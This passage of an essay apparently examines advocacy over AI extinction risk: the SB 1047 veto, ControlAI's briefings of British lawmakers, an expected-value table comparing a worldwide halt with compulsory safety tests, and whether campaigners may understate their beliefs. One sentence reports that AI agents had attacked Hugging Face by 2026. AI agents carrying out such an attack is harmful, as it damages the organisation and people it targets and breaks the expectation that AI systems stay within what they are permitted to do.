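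The fate of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk, fits both sides' theories. The bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too weak to be believable, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz talked about regulation as a handicap in the race with China, which suggested that they had not understood the bill's purpose. He admits that the episode could not show which of them was right. His friend later found the endorsements surprising, but said that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

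Cruz's alarm after Coxon's resignation in 2026 fits Soares's view. But AI agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so the alarm may have been a response to the attack as well as to plain language.

ControlAI's record is better evidence because it is a count of what politicians did. A sceptical reader of Alfour's essay found that only 35 of the 112 signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He then searched for statements on AI by five of the 35, chosen at random. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four he found nothing, or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. He also noted that 33 MPs had signed another motion about AI that February, so 35 signatures might not be hard to get.

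Alfour answered that the campaign had also led to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The sceptic thought this unimpressive, because the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. Another reader distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that stops someone from making a lot of money. ControlAI has achieved the first. The campaign has also spread to Canada, where, according to *Best practices already exist*, one ControlAI employee got a cross-party group of MPs to go on record.

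These results refute the experts who said politicians could not be told about extinction, but they don't establish that briefings about extinction achieve more than other work. The success rate of nearly 75% covers only lawmakers who agreed to a briefing, and Alfour doesn't say how many ignored ControlAI's emails. ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing which lawmakers to brief about extinction and which to brief about more immediate harms. A year later, it could compare the questions the two groups had asked in Parliament and the amendments they had backed.

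Advocates of a coalition rely on the message tests in which extinction ranked last, but those tests measured the public's first reactions and may not predict how a lawmaker would respond after asking questions for half an hour. The audience at Soares's Harvard event also had time to ask questions, though most of them were already worried.

They also point to a petition with about 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Attendance at PauseAI's protests in San Francisco stayed at about 25 to 40. A town can refuse permission for a building but not for superintelligence, so the Pennsylvania residents had a much better chance of getting what they wanted, which may explain why so many of them took part.

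### Asking for a lot or a little

Reviewers who liked most of the book often rejected its policies. One argued that anybody who really expects the apocalypse should compromise, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz calls this a maths problem, and the maths is simple:

expected reduction in risk = chance that governments adopt the policy × reduction if they do.

Suppose Ruth thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 95% and Sam thinks it is 20%. They agree about politics, and both give a worldwide halt a 2% chance of adoption and compulsory safety tests a 40% chance. The figures are invented, and the reductions are in percentage points.

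| Policy | Chance of adoption | Reduction if adopted, Ruth | Reduction if adopted, Sam | Expected reduction, Ruth | Expected reduction, Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | 2% | 90 | 15 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Compulsory safety tests | 40% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Ruth should campaign for the halt and Sam for the tests. Telling Ruth that a halt is unrealistic won't change her mind, because she already thinks so. She would switch to the tests only if the halt's chance of adoption were less than a ninth of her estimate. Ruth and Sam disagree here about how much safety tests would help, although their dispute looks like one about tactics, and opinion polls can't settle that disagreement.

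The calculation leaves out how the two campaigns affect each other. Mowshowitz thinks a demand for a halt can make a smaller request look reasonable, and he wants people with different beliefs to make different requests. He notes that abolitionists, communists and fascists all succeeded with demands that had once been far outside the Overton window. But these movements are well known because they succeeded. To know how often the strategy works, we would also have to count the movements that made equally radical demands and got nothing, or discredited their moderate allies.

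### May one say less than one believes?

Alfour thinks that anyone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy is being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. He also thinks honesty is worthwhile in itself. If he is right, the duty to be honest would be the same if nobody had signed. He cites the 112 signatures to reassure people who wanted to be honest but had heard that it was bound to fail. MIRI also gives both principled and practical reasons, calling candour a good default and a way to bring its ideas into the Overton window.

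A lobbyist for a bill on incident reporting doesn't have to begin with her p(doom), and a legislator who learns it later has little reason to feel deceived. But if a minister asks what worries her most about AI, and she says deepfakes while expecting superintelligence to kill his grandchildren, she has misled him without saying anything false. The test is what he will reasonably conclude from her answer. By that test, Alfour is too strict about official documents. He thinks it is bad for the British government's AI Security Institute to leave extinction out of its report on trends if that is what its staff mainly care about. But readers expect such a report to contain what the institute can support with evidence, not its employees' private fears.

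Campaigners who start with everyday harms face a similar problem. When ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes, a critic accused it of exaggerating their importance because its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots and children could feel used if they later learn that its leaders were thinking about extinction all along. Sherman avoids this by saying openly that extinction is his main concern.

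People who want to sound the alarm must also be honest. Some campaigners regret that AI safety researchers qualified their responses to the book so heavily, and think everyone should have joined in first and hedged later. But a researcher who puts the risk at 10% and repeats "everyone dies" because it gets attention is misstating her beliefs as much as one who hides them. She doesn't need to exaggerate because, as one reader told Soares, a person can say just as firmly that the threat is real and that society should do far more about it.

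Another reader of the same post warned against treating the danger as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker takes him for an idiot, and may not feel free to ask for her reasons. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he had never meant that anyone should pretend to find something obvious.
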